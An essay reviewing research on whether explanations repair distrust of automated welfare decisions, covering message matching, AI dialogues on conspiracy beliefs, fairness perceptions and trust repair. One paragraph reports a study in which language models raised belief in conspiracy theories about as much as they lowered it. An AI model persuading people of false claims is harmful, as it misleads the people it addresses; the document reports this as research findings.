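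Millar (1992), in *Effects of Experience on Matched and Mismatched Arguments and Attitudes*, sets out how each side explained its result. Edwards thought that a matched message works because it addresses the reason a person holds the attitude. Millar and Millar thought that it fails for the same reason, because it threatens the way the person has chosen to think about something. She argues back, and her own arguments persuade her more than the message does. A mismatched message seems irrelevant, so she has little reason to resist it. This explains why people don't argue with it, but it is less clear why a message that seems irrelevant should change their minds.

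Millar suspected that the difference came from how well people knew what they were judging. Edwards had used novel materials, while Millar and Millar had asked about familiar things such as popular soft drinks. A direct attack may change a weak, new attitude but not an older one. To test this, Millar had 42 students try five types of puzzle on a computer and pay attention to how the puzzles made them feel. Some solved one example of each type and others solved five. They rated each puzzle, read a factual and an emotional message that contradicted their rating, and rated it again. A factual message might be that the directions were clear, and an emotional one that the puzzle made people feel confident.

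Factual messages changed ratings more among students who had solved five example puzzles than among those who had solved one. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.14 to 1.40). Emotional messages tended to work better on the less experienced students, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The students' stated agreement with the messages did not follow the predicted pattern at all. Millar reasonably calls the support preliminary, and solving five puzzles is a very different experience from spending years on benefits.

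### Strong opponents

*When Message Tailoring Backfires* (2013) suggests another way to fit the results together, which is that mismatching works on people who are strongly opposed to the message. Its four studies produced these results among opponents:

| Topic | Main basis of attitudes | Result among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Education subsidies | Belief | Emotional message persuaded more |
| A rival university | Feeling | Factual message persuaded more |
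| A rise in tuition fees | Feeling | Factual message persuaded more |
| An online course system | Belief | Factual message provoked more counter-arguing |

The study of tuition fees is the closest to a welfare decision, because people were upset about an institution's proposal that would cost them money. It also controlled for how certain people were of their attitudes, so the result doesn't just reflect opponents being more certain.

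The last study supports Millar and Millar's explanation, since opponents argued hardest against the message that matched their attitude. But attitudes to the course system rested on belief, so the study doesn't show whether angry people argue hardest against emotional messages, which matters more for distrust based on feeling. The research also classified whole topics as emotional or not, although one student may hate a rise in fees while another has calmly worked out that she can't afford it.

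Cameron (1998), in *The Suasory Effect of Affective and Cognitive Messages*, created emotional and factual attitudes toward a fictitious light bulb and found no support for either matching or mismatching the message to the type of attitude.

Part of the trouble may be that researchers mean different things by an emotional attitude. *Affective-cognitive matching in persuasion*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes three meanings. The attitude can consist mainly of feelings, the person holding it can believe that it does, or the person can generally prefer emotional information to factual information. The welfare applicant's attitude could easily be emotional in only the first sense. She is furious with the office, but she would insist that her view rests on the fact that it lost her records, and she enjoys checking sums. A letter that matches her attitude in the first sense would therefore not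 match it in the other two.

### What the applicant should receive

Suppose the city can send the applicant either a warm letter, in which a caseworker acknowledges how upsetting an investigation is, or a factual one, which states how long investigations take and how often they end with the claimant cleared. The work of Edwards and of Fabrigar and Petty predicts that the warm letter would help more, because her distrust rests on anger. Millar and Millar's theory predicts that she would argue with the warm letter. She would read that the office cares about her and think that an office that cared would have kept her file, but she would have no ready answer to a figure on the length of investigations.

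Given Millar's later experiment, the prediction depends on what the applicant is angry about. She has dealt with the office for years, so facts should do more to change her attitude to it. Her attitude to the model is new, and a warm letter might still affect it. The results on strong opponents favour facts in both cases. They also suggest that her neighbour, who has never been investigated and is slightly uneasy about the model, might respond better to warmth. A city that tested its letters on people like the neighbour could therefore choose the wrong letter for the applicant.

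These results are more encouraging for explanation than the idea that facts can't change feelings. But the factual messages in these experiments were arguments, which told people something good about a thing they disliked or something bad about a thing they liked. A table showing that several addresses added 0.7 to the applicant's score is also factual, but it contains nothing in the city's favour. Even the more persuasive of two messages can also leave its reader almost as hostile as before.

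People with a moral objection may need a moral argument. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies in which the more a person's attitude already rested on moral concerns, the greater the advantage of a moral appeal over a non-moral one. This matching effect suggests that someone who thinks it wrong to rank poor people by suspicion won't care that the model saves money, but she might listen to the argument that investigators without a model investigate more innocent people, if that is true. Some people who say no benefit would change their minds may never have heard a moral argument for the other side.

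### How much matching helps

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments with more than 206,000 participants. The experiments matched messages to people's motivations, such as their goals, needs and values. This covers more than matching emotional messages to emotional attitudes, so the results can't settle the dispute between Edwards and the Millars, but they give an idea of how much a city could gain by writing different letters for different people.

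Matched messages were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.20, or about 0.40 standard deviations. A system's explainability has a similar average correlation with trust, but the two figures measure different things. Most matching experiments compared one persuasive message with another, so 0.20 is the benefit of choosing the better message.

That average is probably too high for a welfare office. It includes comparisons with messages that conflicted with people's motivations, where the correlation was 0.30. The comparison with generic messages, where it was 0.17, is more relevant to an office that now sends everyone the same letter. The correlation also fell from 0.22 when researchers created the motivation themselves to 0.17 when they measured it and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, such as a person's culture. An office can't choose what its applicants' distrust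 rests on and would usually have to infer it. Nearly two thirds of the experiments used students, and the correlation fell below 0.10 among patients and people at risk of an illness, who perhaps resemble welfare applicants more than students do.

The results also varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about half of all effects to be 0.20 or higher and about a tenth to be −0.20 or lower. If the effects follow a bell curve, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.31, and roughly a quarter of matched messages would do worse than the message they replaced.

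The harm from guessing wrong may also exceed the benefit of guessing right. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (2025), appeals to the opposite side's values, such as conservative values for liberals, did more harm than appeals to people's own values did good. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for messages about climate policy. Targeted messages worked better than a broad appeal only among people who already supported climate protection.

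If p is the probability that the office classifies an applicant correctly, different letters are worth sending only when

p × (gain from the right letter) > (1 − p) × (loss from the wrong letter)

If the wrong letter does twice as much harm as the right one does good, the office has to classify more than two thirds of applicants correctly for the letters to do more good than harm. It would have to do this using files that don't record why applicants are upset. It may well do better to write one clear letter for everybody and let people reply to it.

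### Factual dialogues with conspiracy believers

Many psychologists have argued that conspiracy beliefs meet a need, such as for certainty or control, and so resist counterevidence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation.

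Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. But a reduction of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is still above the midpoint. About a quarter of participants ended up below the midpoint.

In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. Most changes made little difference, but the model was much less persuasive when it could not use facts and evidence. That same year, Esther Boissin and colleagues reported that the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Both results count against the idea that people were persuaded because the machine was pleasant or seemed impartial.

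In a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues found that when people were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a model could raise their belief in it about as much as it could lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Accurate information therefore has some advantage, but claims that merely sound like evidence can also change people's minds.

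These studies refute the most pessimistic view, that facts can't change a belief that meets an emotional need. They don't show that facts can remove anger, because they mainly measured how strongly people believed something. Someone can stop believing that the government staged an attack and still despise the government.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) gives some evidence of such a gap. It reports on a study in which many participants moderated their policy opinions after reading arguments written by AI, but did not reliably come to see their political opponents as more reasonable or more worthy of respect. The applicant might likewise accept that the model is fairly accurate without thinking any better of the officials who use it.

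### Tailored dialogues and standard explanations

A standard explanation answers a question that the office has chosen, usually "how did the model reach this score?" In the conspiracy dialogues, people said what they believed and why, the language model replied to those reasons, and people could object to the reply. The language model also argued that a specific claim was false, whereas a table of contributions contains no argument.

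It is unclear how much of the effect came from tailoring. The political study that PsyPost describes found that a single, generally persuasive argument worked about as well as a customised debate. Tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories, because believers in the same theory may rely on quite different details, and a general rebuttal can easily miss the one that matters to them. Most objections to a well-known policy are widely shared, so one good argument can answer many people.

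Suppose the office lost the asset records the applicant sent in, and she tells its chatbot so. Standard letters don't answer complaints this specific. A chatbot with access to her file could, but if it is truthful, it will have to agree with her. In the 2024 study, the conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. Likewise, a factual conversation should not make the applicant drop a true belief about the office.

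The dialogue could still help if someone acted on it. If her records were restored, her score would fall below the city's threshold, and an official could call off the investigation. A chatbot that can only discuss her score would leave her grievance unresolved and annoy her further. She may also doubt anything it tells her, because it belongs to the office she is complaining about. The model in the conspiracy studies had no part in the alleged plots, so those studies provide little evidence about how far people believe an accused party that defends itself.

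### People who know more about AI

In the news article *The More People Learn About AI*, Wilkins (2026) infers from recent American polls that learning about AI puts people off it. In those polls, 70% of US adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, six points more than in 2024. The share who think it does more harm than good has risen from 31% to 39% over the past year. If Wilkins is right, efforts to explain AI often wrongly assume that people will like it better once they understand it.

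Both figures come from a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, which supports a weaker claim. Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity and negative perceptions have both increased in every age group. This doesn't mean that the people who learned more are the ones who turned against AI. Suppose that 36% of the knowledgeable people and 46% of everyone else think AI does more harm than good. The national figure would then be

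0.70 × 36% + 0.30 × 46% = 39%

This matches the poll exactly, although in this invented example the people who know more are the less negative ones.

The longer-term trend doesn't fit the headline well either. The share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup. Americans are unlikely to have become less familiar with AI in that time.

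Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also report that more people use AI while opinion of it is poor. Views about jobs and businesses could be driving opinion down. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten adults in the Gallup poll expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly. A person could hold both views without knowing anything about how AI works.

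The evidence about individuals is better. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it, both across countries and in six further studies. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem, but they did not think it more capable or more ethical.

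This conflicts with the international survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which people who knew more about AI tended to trust it more. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their knowledge, and enthusiasts may overrate theirs. Trusting AI also differs from wanting to use it, since someone can enjoy a chatbot's poems without relying on it for anything important.

If Tully and colleagues are right about awe, information can change a feeling, though here it removes a pleasant one, much as a conjuring trick is less impressive once explained. The correlation alone can't establish this, because people who are less easily awed may be more likely to study how AI works. But the correlation weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, which fits the awe explanation.

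Scoring welfare applications is probably one of those tasks. Few applicants feel awe at a fraud score, so learning how it works can't reduce their awe much. Tully and colleagues also studied people who could choose whether to use AI, whereas the applicant has to accept the city's model to get her benefits.

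## How people judge whether an automated decision is fair

The welfare applicant can't avoid the city's model, but she can still judge whether the city treated her fairly. Much of her anger is about fairness, because the office lost her file, held her moves against her and never asked why she had moved. Research on fairness also covers whether people feel the decision-maker respects them, a question most studies of trust in AI leave out.

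### Four parts of fairness

In 2001 the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt divided perceived fairness into four parts. The applicant could judge her case differently on each:

| Part | What it concerns | The applicant's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive justice | Whether people get the outcome they deserve | Unfair, because her claim was honest |
| Procedural justice | Whether the decision-maker uses a sound method and suitable facts | Unfair, because the city held her moves and its own lost file against her |
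| Interpersonal justice | Whether officials treat people with dignity and respect | Unfair, because nobody spoke to her |
| Informational justice | Whether the explanation is candid, thorough and suited to the person | Fair, because the table of contributions was true and complete |

Psychologists usually expect people's judgments of the explanation, the procedure and the outcome to support each other. *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) describes the reasoning. A thorough explanation helps people assess the procedure, and people who think the procedure was fair are more likely to think the outcome was fair too. But the explanation can also help them see that the procedure is a bad one.

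People care about the procedure behind a decision as well as its outcome. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people value fair procedures because these give them some control over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler thought this was incomplete. In their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, they argued that people also care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and infer it from how the authorities treat them. An official who listens to a woman and gives her reasons shows her that she counts. She concludes the opposite if he loses her file and sends a form letter, even if she gets her money in the end.

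This suggests another way for an explanation to reduce distrust. The chain described earlier ran from explanation through understanding and belief to feeling. Lind and Tyler's argument allows a shorter one:

explanation → sign of respect → feeling → trust

The applicant might feel better because somebody thought she was owed reasons, even if she skips the arithmetic. This still depends on her believing that the office acted in good faith, but she could believe that without understanding the model. If Lind and Tyler are right, an explanation with almost no content should still help a little, and a complete one could do harm if she finds it insulting.

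### Reduced to a percentage

Some people find explanations insulting. Binns and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about imaginary decisions by a computer, such as refusing someone a loan or a promotion. Some cases came with no explanation, and the others came with one of four kinds: a list of factors and their influence, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people who shared the person's age, sex or habits.

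One participant objected that the computer was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another's sarcastic comment on the refused promotion is almost exactly Lind and Tyler's point: "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" A third thought the precise figures in some explanations were "mean" because she couldn't see why the cut-off was where it was, and the figures in the applicant's table are even more precise.

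Participants were happier when an explanation told the person what they could do differently. One participant approved of a man being refused a loan because the explanation included ways he could have qualified, such as borrowing less. Participants were less forgiving of decisions that depended on things nobody can choose, such as sex or place of birth.

Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the larger one, 325 people each saw 12 cases, all with the same kind of explanation or all with none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the smaller one, 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same person. The differences were clearer, and people rated the decision least fair when the explanation described a similar past case. The larger experiment is closer to the applicant's situation, since she gets only one letter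 and can't compare it with others. But the reported tests compare the four kinds with each other, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

People's ratings of how well they understood the process were only loosely related to how fair they thought it was, with a correlation of 0.40. Perceived fairness was more closely related to whether they thought the person deserved the outcome, at 0.69. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) found a weaker link between understanding and procedural fairness in a pilot with 58 people. The correlation was 0.23, which could be chance in so small a sample, while procedural fairness correlated at 0.78 with the system's perceived trustworthiness.

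Binns and colleagues dropped Colquitt's questions about respect, partly because people found them hard to apply to a computer. Their numbers therefore cover only three of the four parts, although some of the participants' sharpest remarks were about respect.

### Empty reasons and human signatures

An explanation that gives people no information is a better test of the respect route. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) included one in an experiment with 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters to an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's programme. They rated the fairness of the decision and of the person's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

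Some participants saw letters with a human signature. Others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The emptiest reason was a sentence stating that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The table gives the average ratings relative to a signed letter with no reason, calculated from the published estimates:

| Reason in the letter | Signed by a person | Fully automated |
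|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The rule, and why it led to this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

The empty sentence raised fairness ratings by 0.40 points in signed letters and 0.30 in automated ones. This fits the respect route and the suggestion from the Dutch police experiments that people respond to the effort of explaining. However, the sentence does contain the claim that somebody followed rules. A refusal with no reason may also seem rude, so the sentence may only have removed that rudeness.

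A specific reason had about twice the effect of the empty sentence in signed letters and four times the effect in automated ones. So content matters, but a specific reason is also better evidence of respect, because it shows that the authority considered this person's case. The experiment can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the respect it shows.

It does allow a rough comparison between explaining a decision and involving a human. A human signature raised ratings by 0.58 points when the letter gave no reason, but by only about 0.2 when it gave a specific one. People also rated an automated letter with a specific reason well above a signed letter with none, so an authority that can do only one of the two should probably explain its decisions.

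This may not apply to fraud scores. "There are no free places near your home" is a simple reason that few people would dispute is relevant, while "You have had several addresses" is much easier to dispute. A signature also provides very little human contact, and a half-hour conversation with a caseworker might matter far more. Participants hardly distinguished the outcome from the treatment, as their ratings of the two correlated at 0.88, so Colquitt's four parts may be less distinct in people's minds than in theory.

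Human judgement seems to matter more for some decisions than for others. In Min Kyung Lee's 2018 study comparing human and algorithmic managers, people thought algorithms were less fair at tasks that seem to need human skills, such as hiring and evaluating work. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports that Lee's participants thought algorithms lacked intuition and couldn't make subjective judgements. Participants judged a human manager's fairness by authority, and an algorithm's by efficiency and objectivity.

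Lee also tested whether people would react less emotionally to an algorithm, since it has no intentions. *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2024) reports that their reactions were similar or more negative. Working out whether the applicant moved house because she is dishonest or because her landlord sold the building surely seems to need human skills, so she may well feel the same.

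### More information

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied how much people learned about a rejected loan application. Each of the 397 participants saw one of four amounts of information and then rated informational fairness and trustworthiness on five-point scales:

| What people saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The rejection only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
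| Also the factors used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also the factors' order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three ways to get the loan | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Ratings of informational fairness rose by almost a full point and ratings of trustworthiness by half a point. The increase in informational fairness is not very surprising, because it was measured by asking people whether they had received adequate information. The first group also never learned that a computer had made the decision, so comparisons with that group mix the effect of information with the effect of automation.

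In the researchers' statistical model, the link from the amount of information to informational fairness was 0.37, and the link from informational fairness to trustworthiness was 0.78. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.29, but a direct effect of −0.09 reduced the total to 0.20. More information went with more trust insofar as people felt better informed. Among people who felt equally well informed, those who had seen more information trusted the system slightly less.

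The participants' comments suggest why. Many objected to the factors, which included gender, education and marital status. In 72% of the responses about unsuitable factors, participants called them irrelevant to whether someone would repay a loan, and in 28% they called their use morally wrong. Some participants took the inclusion of gender as a sign of bad intent, while others were reassured to learn that it was the least important factor. Those who objected felt adequately informed but disliked what they had learned, much like the applicant.

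### Getting what you want

People also think a decision is fairer when it goes their way. Wang and colleagues tested this on workers at Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would get a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more. Each worker saw a randomly chosen pass or fail result. They also read how the algorithm was created and how often it made mistakes about different demographic groups.

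Passing raised fairness ratings more than the absence of group bias did. If the two effects add up, workers who passed would on average rate a heavily biased algorithm as fairer than workers who failed would rate an unbiased one. The outcome had less effect on the ratings of people with more education. Kim and colleagues mention some studies in which the outcome had marginal or null effects.

A welfare office should therefore be wary of surveys showing that most applicants think its model is fair, because most applicants may simply be people whom its decisions did not harm. Explanation might reduce the outcome's influence on judgments of fairness, as a short account of the procedure seemed to do for disappointed learners in Kizilcec's grading experiment. But Wang and colleagues also found that bias reduced perceived fairness more when the description of the algorithm's development was more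 transparent.

Most of the other experiments on explanation use only refusals, which makes sense because people rarely ask why they got a loan. But this means they can't compare the effect of a good explanation with that of a good result. Cancelling the investigation would probably do more for the applicant than any letter.

### A human in charge or a chance to object

If an office can't change the result, it could have a human oversee the decision or let people challenge it. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared explanation, human oversight and contestability (the chance to challenge a decision) in one experiment about loans. Explanations improved perceptions of informational fairness, and contestability improved perceptions of procedural fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight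 affected either.

This makes explanation unlikely to resolve the applicant's grievance, because she already thinks the information is adequate and is objecting to the procedure. Giving her a way to tell the city that it lost her file would address that objection directly. Yet in the benefits study by Dong and colleagues, telling people about a right of appeal did not noticeably make them more willing to let an AI decide. The two results are compatible, because someone can think an appeal makes the procedure fairer and still want a human to make the initial decision.

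The finding on oversight is less settled. Henning and Langenbach cite earlier experiments in which more human oversight and a right to a hearing each raised perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests more cautiously that the mere presence of oversight may not be enough. "Human oversight" could mean an official who rereads the whole file or one who approves decisions with little review. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore study how different configurations of decision-makers affect perceived fairness.

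Explanation and contestability also depend on each other, since it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing what it is based on. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviewees said they would want help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and someone who was properly responsible for it.

In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), Yurrita argues that an explanation should therefore go beyond the individual result and cover the reasons for building and using the system. The applicant could then learn why the city thinks it fair to count her addresses, and she would also learn that people decided to count them.

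### Less outrage at machines

Learning about those people may make her angrier. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of how people react to discrimination in hiring. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. The cause was the screening of applications, where either a personnel specialist or an algorithm gave women lower ratings. The table shows the results of the seven studies that compared the two:

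| Study | People | What they rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Prejudice behind the ratings (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 (not significant) |
| 4 | 211 | Negative view of the company (0–100) | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 155 | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |
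| 6 | 783 | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| 8 | 225 | The company's legal liability (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 |

People were less outraged by the algorithm, apparently because they saw less prejudice in it. In the second study, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers took perceived prejudice into account. When the screening favoured women, participants in the fourth study also gave the company less credit if an algorithm had done it.

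The effect is fairly small, and in two of the studies it was not significant until the researchers added more participants. Adding participants in this way makes false positives more likely, but the results remained significant after a correction for it. Five further experiments also found the effect, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain.

The fifth study surveyed Norwegian technology workers, who were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. They may think of discrimination by an algorithm as a problem with the data. If so, explaining how models learn could calm people about discrimination without reducing it.

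The third study is the most relevant to a public office because it measured anger at the organisation. Before participants heard about any discrimination, they were already more outraged at the company that used an algorithm than at the one that used a person (23.6 against 11.4). The discrimination then raised their outrage at the first company by less, and the two ended up roughly level, so an office can't count on an algorithm to protect it from blame. These results may help to reconcile the studies with Lee's, because people can resent being judged by an algorithm and still see less malice in its mistakes.

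Nearly all the participants were also bystanders, and the eighth study deliberately included only men. In the large British sample, the gap was clear among men and only marginal among women. Kim and colleagues came closer to the victim's position by asking 604 Americans to imagine an automated system treating them worse or better than a friend of another race in nine situations, such as applying for a loan or passing through an immigration kiosk. People of colour thought the system less fair, and trusted it less, when it disadvantaged them rather than their friend. White participants showed the opposite pattern. The study had no human decision-maker for comparison, so it can't show whether victims excuse algorithms more than they excuse people. It does suggest that bystanders' reactions are a poor guide to how people who have faced discrimination before will react.

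### Explanations that reveal human choices

Suppose the applicant first assumes that the computer found a pattern in old cases and that nobody meant her any harm. Then she learns from a fuller explanation, of the kind Yurrita recommends, that officials decided to include people's address history and chose a threshold that treats a missed case as three times as bad as a needless investigation. She now has people to blame and some idea of what they think of people like her.

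The sixth study by Bigman and colleagues is the best evidence that this could make her angrier. Some participants learned who had programmed the discriminatory algorithm. Average outrage was 5.83 when the programmers came from a company known for its hostility to women, almost the same as for a human discriminator, and 4.96 when they came from a company that was founded by women and treated women well. Information about the people behind the algorithm could therefore raise or lower outrage, depending on what it implied about their motives.

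So a fuller explanation doesn't have to backfire. If the officials had checked whether address history led them to suspect honest people, and had limited its weight for that reason, knowing this might make the applicant less angry. She might also see it as the respect that Lind and Tyler meant.

But the sixth study was about the programmers' reputation, and participants were not told how the algorithm worked or what choices had gone into it. A bad impression of the company may have affected their other judgments. The seventh study is another reason for caution, because describing the algorithm as humanlike made people see more prejudice in it but did not make them more outraged overall. The objections to gender in the loan experiment and the finding that transparency made bias more damaging are both consistent with the sixth study. Still, a direct test would have to give people the same decision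 with and without an account of the human choices behind it, and measure their anger at the office.

The applicant's extra anger might not be a bad result, because it would be aimed at the officials who chose to count her addresses and who can stop counting them.

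## What an explanation does after trust has been broken

In most experiments on explanation, people rate their trust in a system that is new to them. The welfare office, however, has to repair trust that the applicant has already lost.

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) gives three reasons why trust may be harder to repair than to build. People often trust a stranger quite a lot at first because they have no evidence against him. A violation removes that benefit of the doubt, so trust can fall below where it started. The offender then has to overcome a bad expectation as well as create a good one. People also remember the violation and hold it against him even while he behaves well.

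Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, list four things an offender can offer. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame, an explanation gives the reason for what happened, and a promise is about future behaviour. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that saying nothing has the weaknesses of both apology and denial, because it neither disputes the offender's guilt nor signals that he will do better.

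### Incompetence and dishonesty

Whether an apology or a denial works better depends on what people think went wrong. In the first of two experiments by Kim and colleagues, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in the other of doing it on purpose. The candidate either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

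The table shows how willing students were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two columns of figures come from a separate pilot with 71 students, who rated her just before and just after the accusation.

| Accusation | Before it | After it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She did it on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

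When the accusation was incompetence, the apology restored about 64% of the lost trust, compared with 48% for the denial. The denial restored more when the accusation was dishonesty, at 86% compared with 55% for the apology.

The proposed reason is that people interpret a single bad act differently when judging competence than when judging honesty. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, while one impressive success is strong evidence of competence. Honest people hardly ever cheat, so one act of cheating is strong evidence of dishonesty. One honest act proves very little, because dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time.

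A hypothetical example shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose an employer thinks an accountant is 80% likely to be competent and 80% likely to be honest, or odds of 4 to 1 for each.

| What she does | Chance if competent or honest | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a mistake | 5% | 20% | 1/4 |
| Gets a difficult return right | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Files a false return on purpose | 0.1% | 10% | 1/100 |
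| Files an honest return | 99.9% | 90% | 1.11 |

One mistake cuts the odds that she is competent from 4:1 to 1:1, and correctly completing two difficult returns more than makes up for it. One deliberately false return cuts the odds that she is honest from 4:1 to 1:25, and she would have to file about 44 honest returns to bring those odds back to 4:1.

On this account, an explanation can help a lot if it persuades people that they have misclassified the failure. If the applicant suspects that the office "lost" her file to avoid paying her, evidence of an ordinary filing mistake would move her from the third row of the table to the first. An explanation can also move someone the other way.

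Denial looks like a worse choice once the facts come out. In the second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the candidate guilty or innocent. The original pattern held on average. But when the board found her guilty of cheating, students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had apologised (2.63) or denied it (2.72), and they were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it (2.82) than if she had apologised (4.07). A welfare office should expect the facts to come out, because a court or a journalist may eventually see its records.

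The evidence on organisations is mixed. *Denial Outperforms Apology* found that denial worked better than apology for an accused company, although crisis communication specialists had generally recommended apology. In *Communication After an Integrity-Based Trust Violation*, an experiment with 368 people, apology repaired trust better than an excuse or a refusal insofar as people found it more credible, but it also had a drawback, probably that it admitted responsibility.

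Kim and colleagues measured students' beliefs about the candidate and intentions towards her, but did not ask whether they felt angry. The students had little reason to be angry, since she had done nothing to them. The study also had no condition in which she only explained herself.

### Errors and choices

Both groups in the first experiment heard about the same incorrect tax return, so the difference in their reactions came from the recruiter's account of why the candidate filed it. With an automated decision, the office and the person affected may explain the failure differently. The office sees the lost file as a lapse by a busy clerk, while the applicant may take it as a sign that nobody there cares what happens to people like her. People also don't fully separate failures of competence from failures of integrity. In the pilot, the charge of incompetence also lowered ratings of the candidate's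 integrity, from 5.32 to 3.51.

The fraud score is harder to classify. The city set its threshold so low that it could expect most investigations of people with the applicant's score to be needless. If investigators clear her, the city will probably call her case a false positive, which sounds like an error, but the model worked as intended and the city had in effect chosen to investigate people like her.

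Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested how much it matters whether a failure is explained as an error or a choice. They had 44 students carry out two simulated military missions behind a guide who was supposed to steer them clear of explosives. The guide was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the others. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The guide then acknowledged having exposed the student to danger and gave a reason. In one mission the reason was an error, a sensor too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other it was a choice to take the quickest route because they were losing time.

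Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity on five-point scales:

| Reason given | Quality | Before the explosion | After it | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

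Hearing about the error restored perceived benevolence and integrity almost completely, while hearing about the choice lowered perceived benevolence further than the explosion had. Whether the guide was a robot or a human made no significant difference.

I think this is the most useful result for the welfare office, because it shows that a clear and truthful explanation can make distrust worse. The applicant's table of contributions mostly describes the city's choices. A letter admitting that a clerk mislaid her file would describe an error, and might improve her opinion of the office. But the office can't honestly blame an error for a problem that came from the city's choices.

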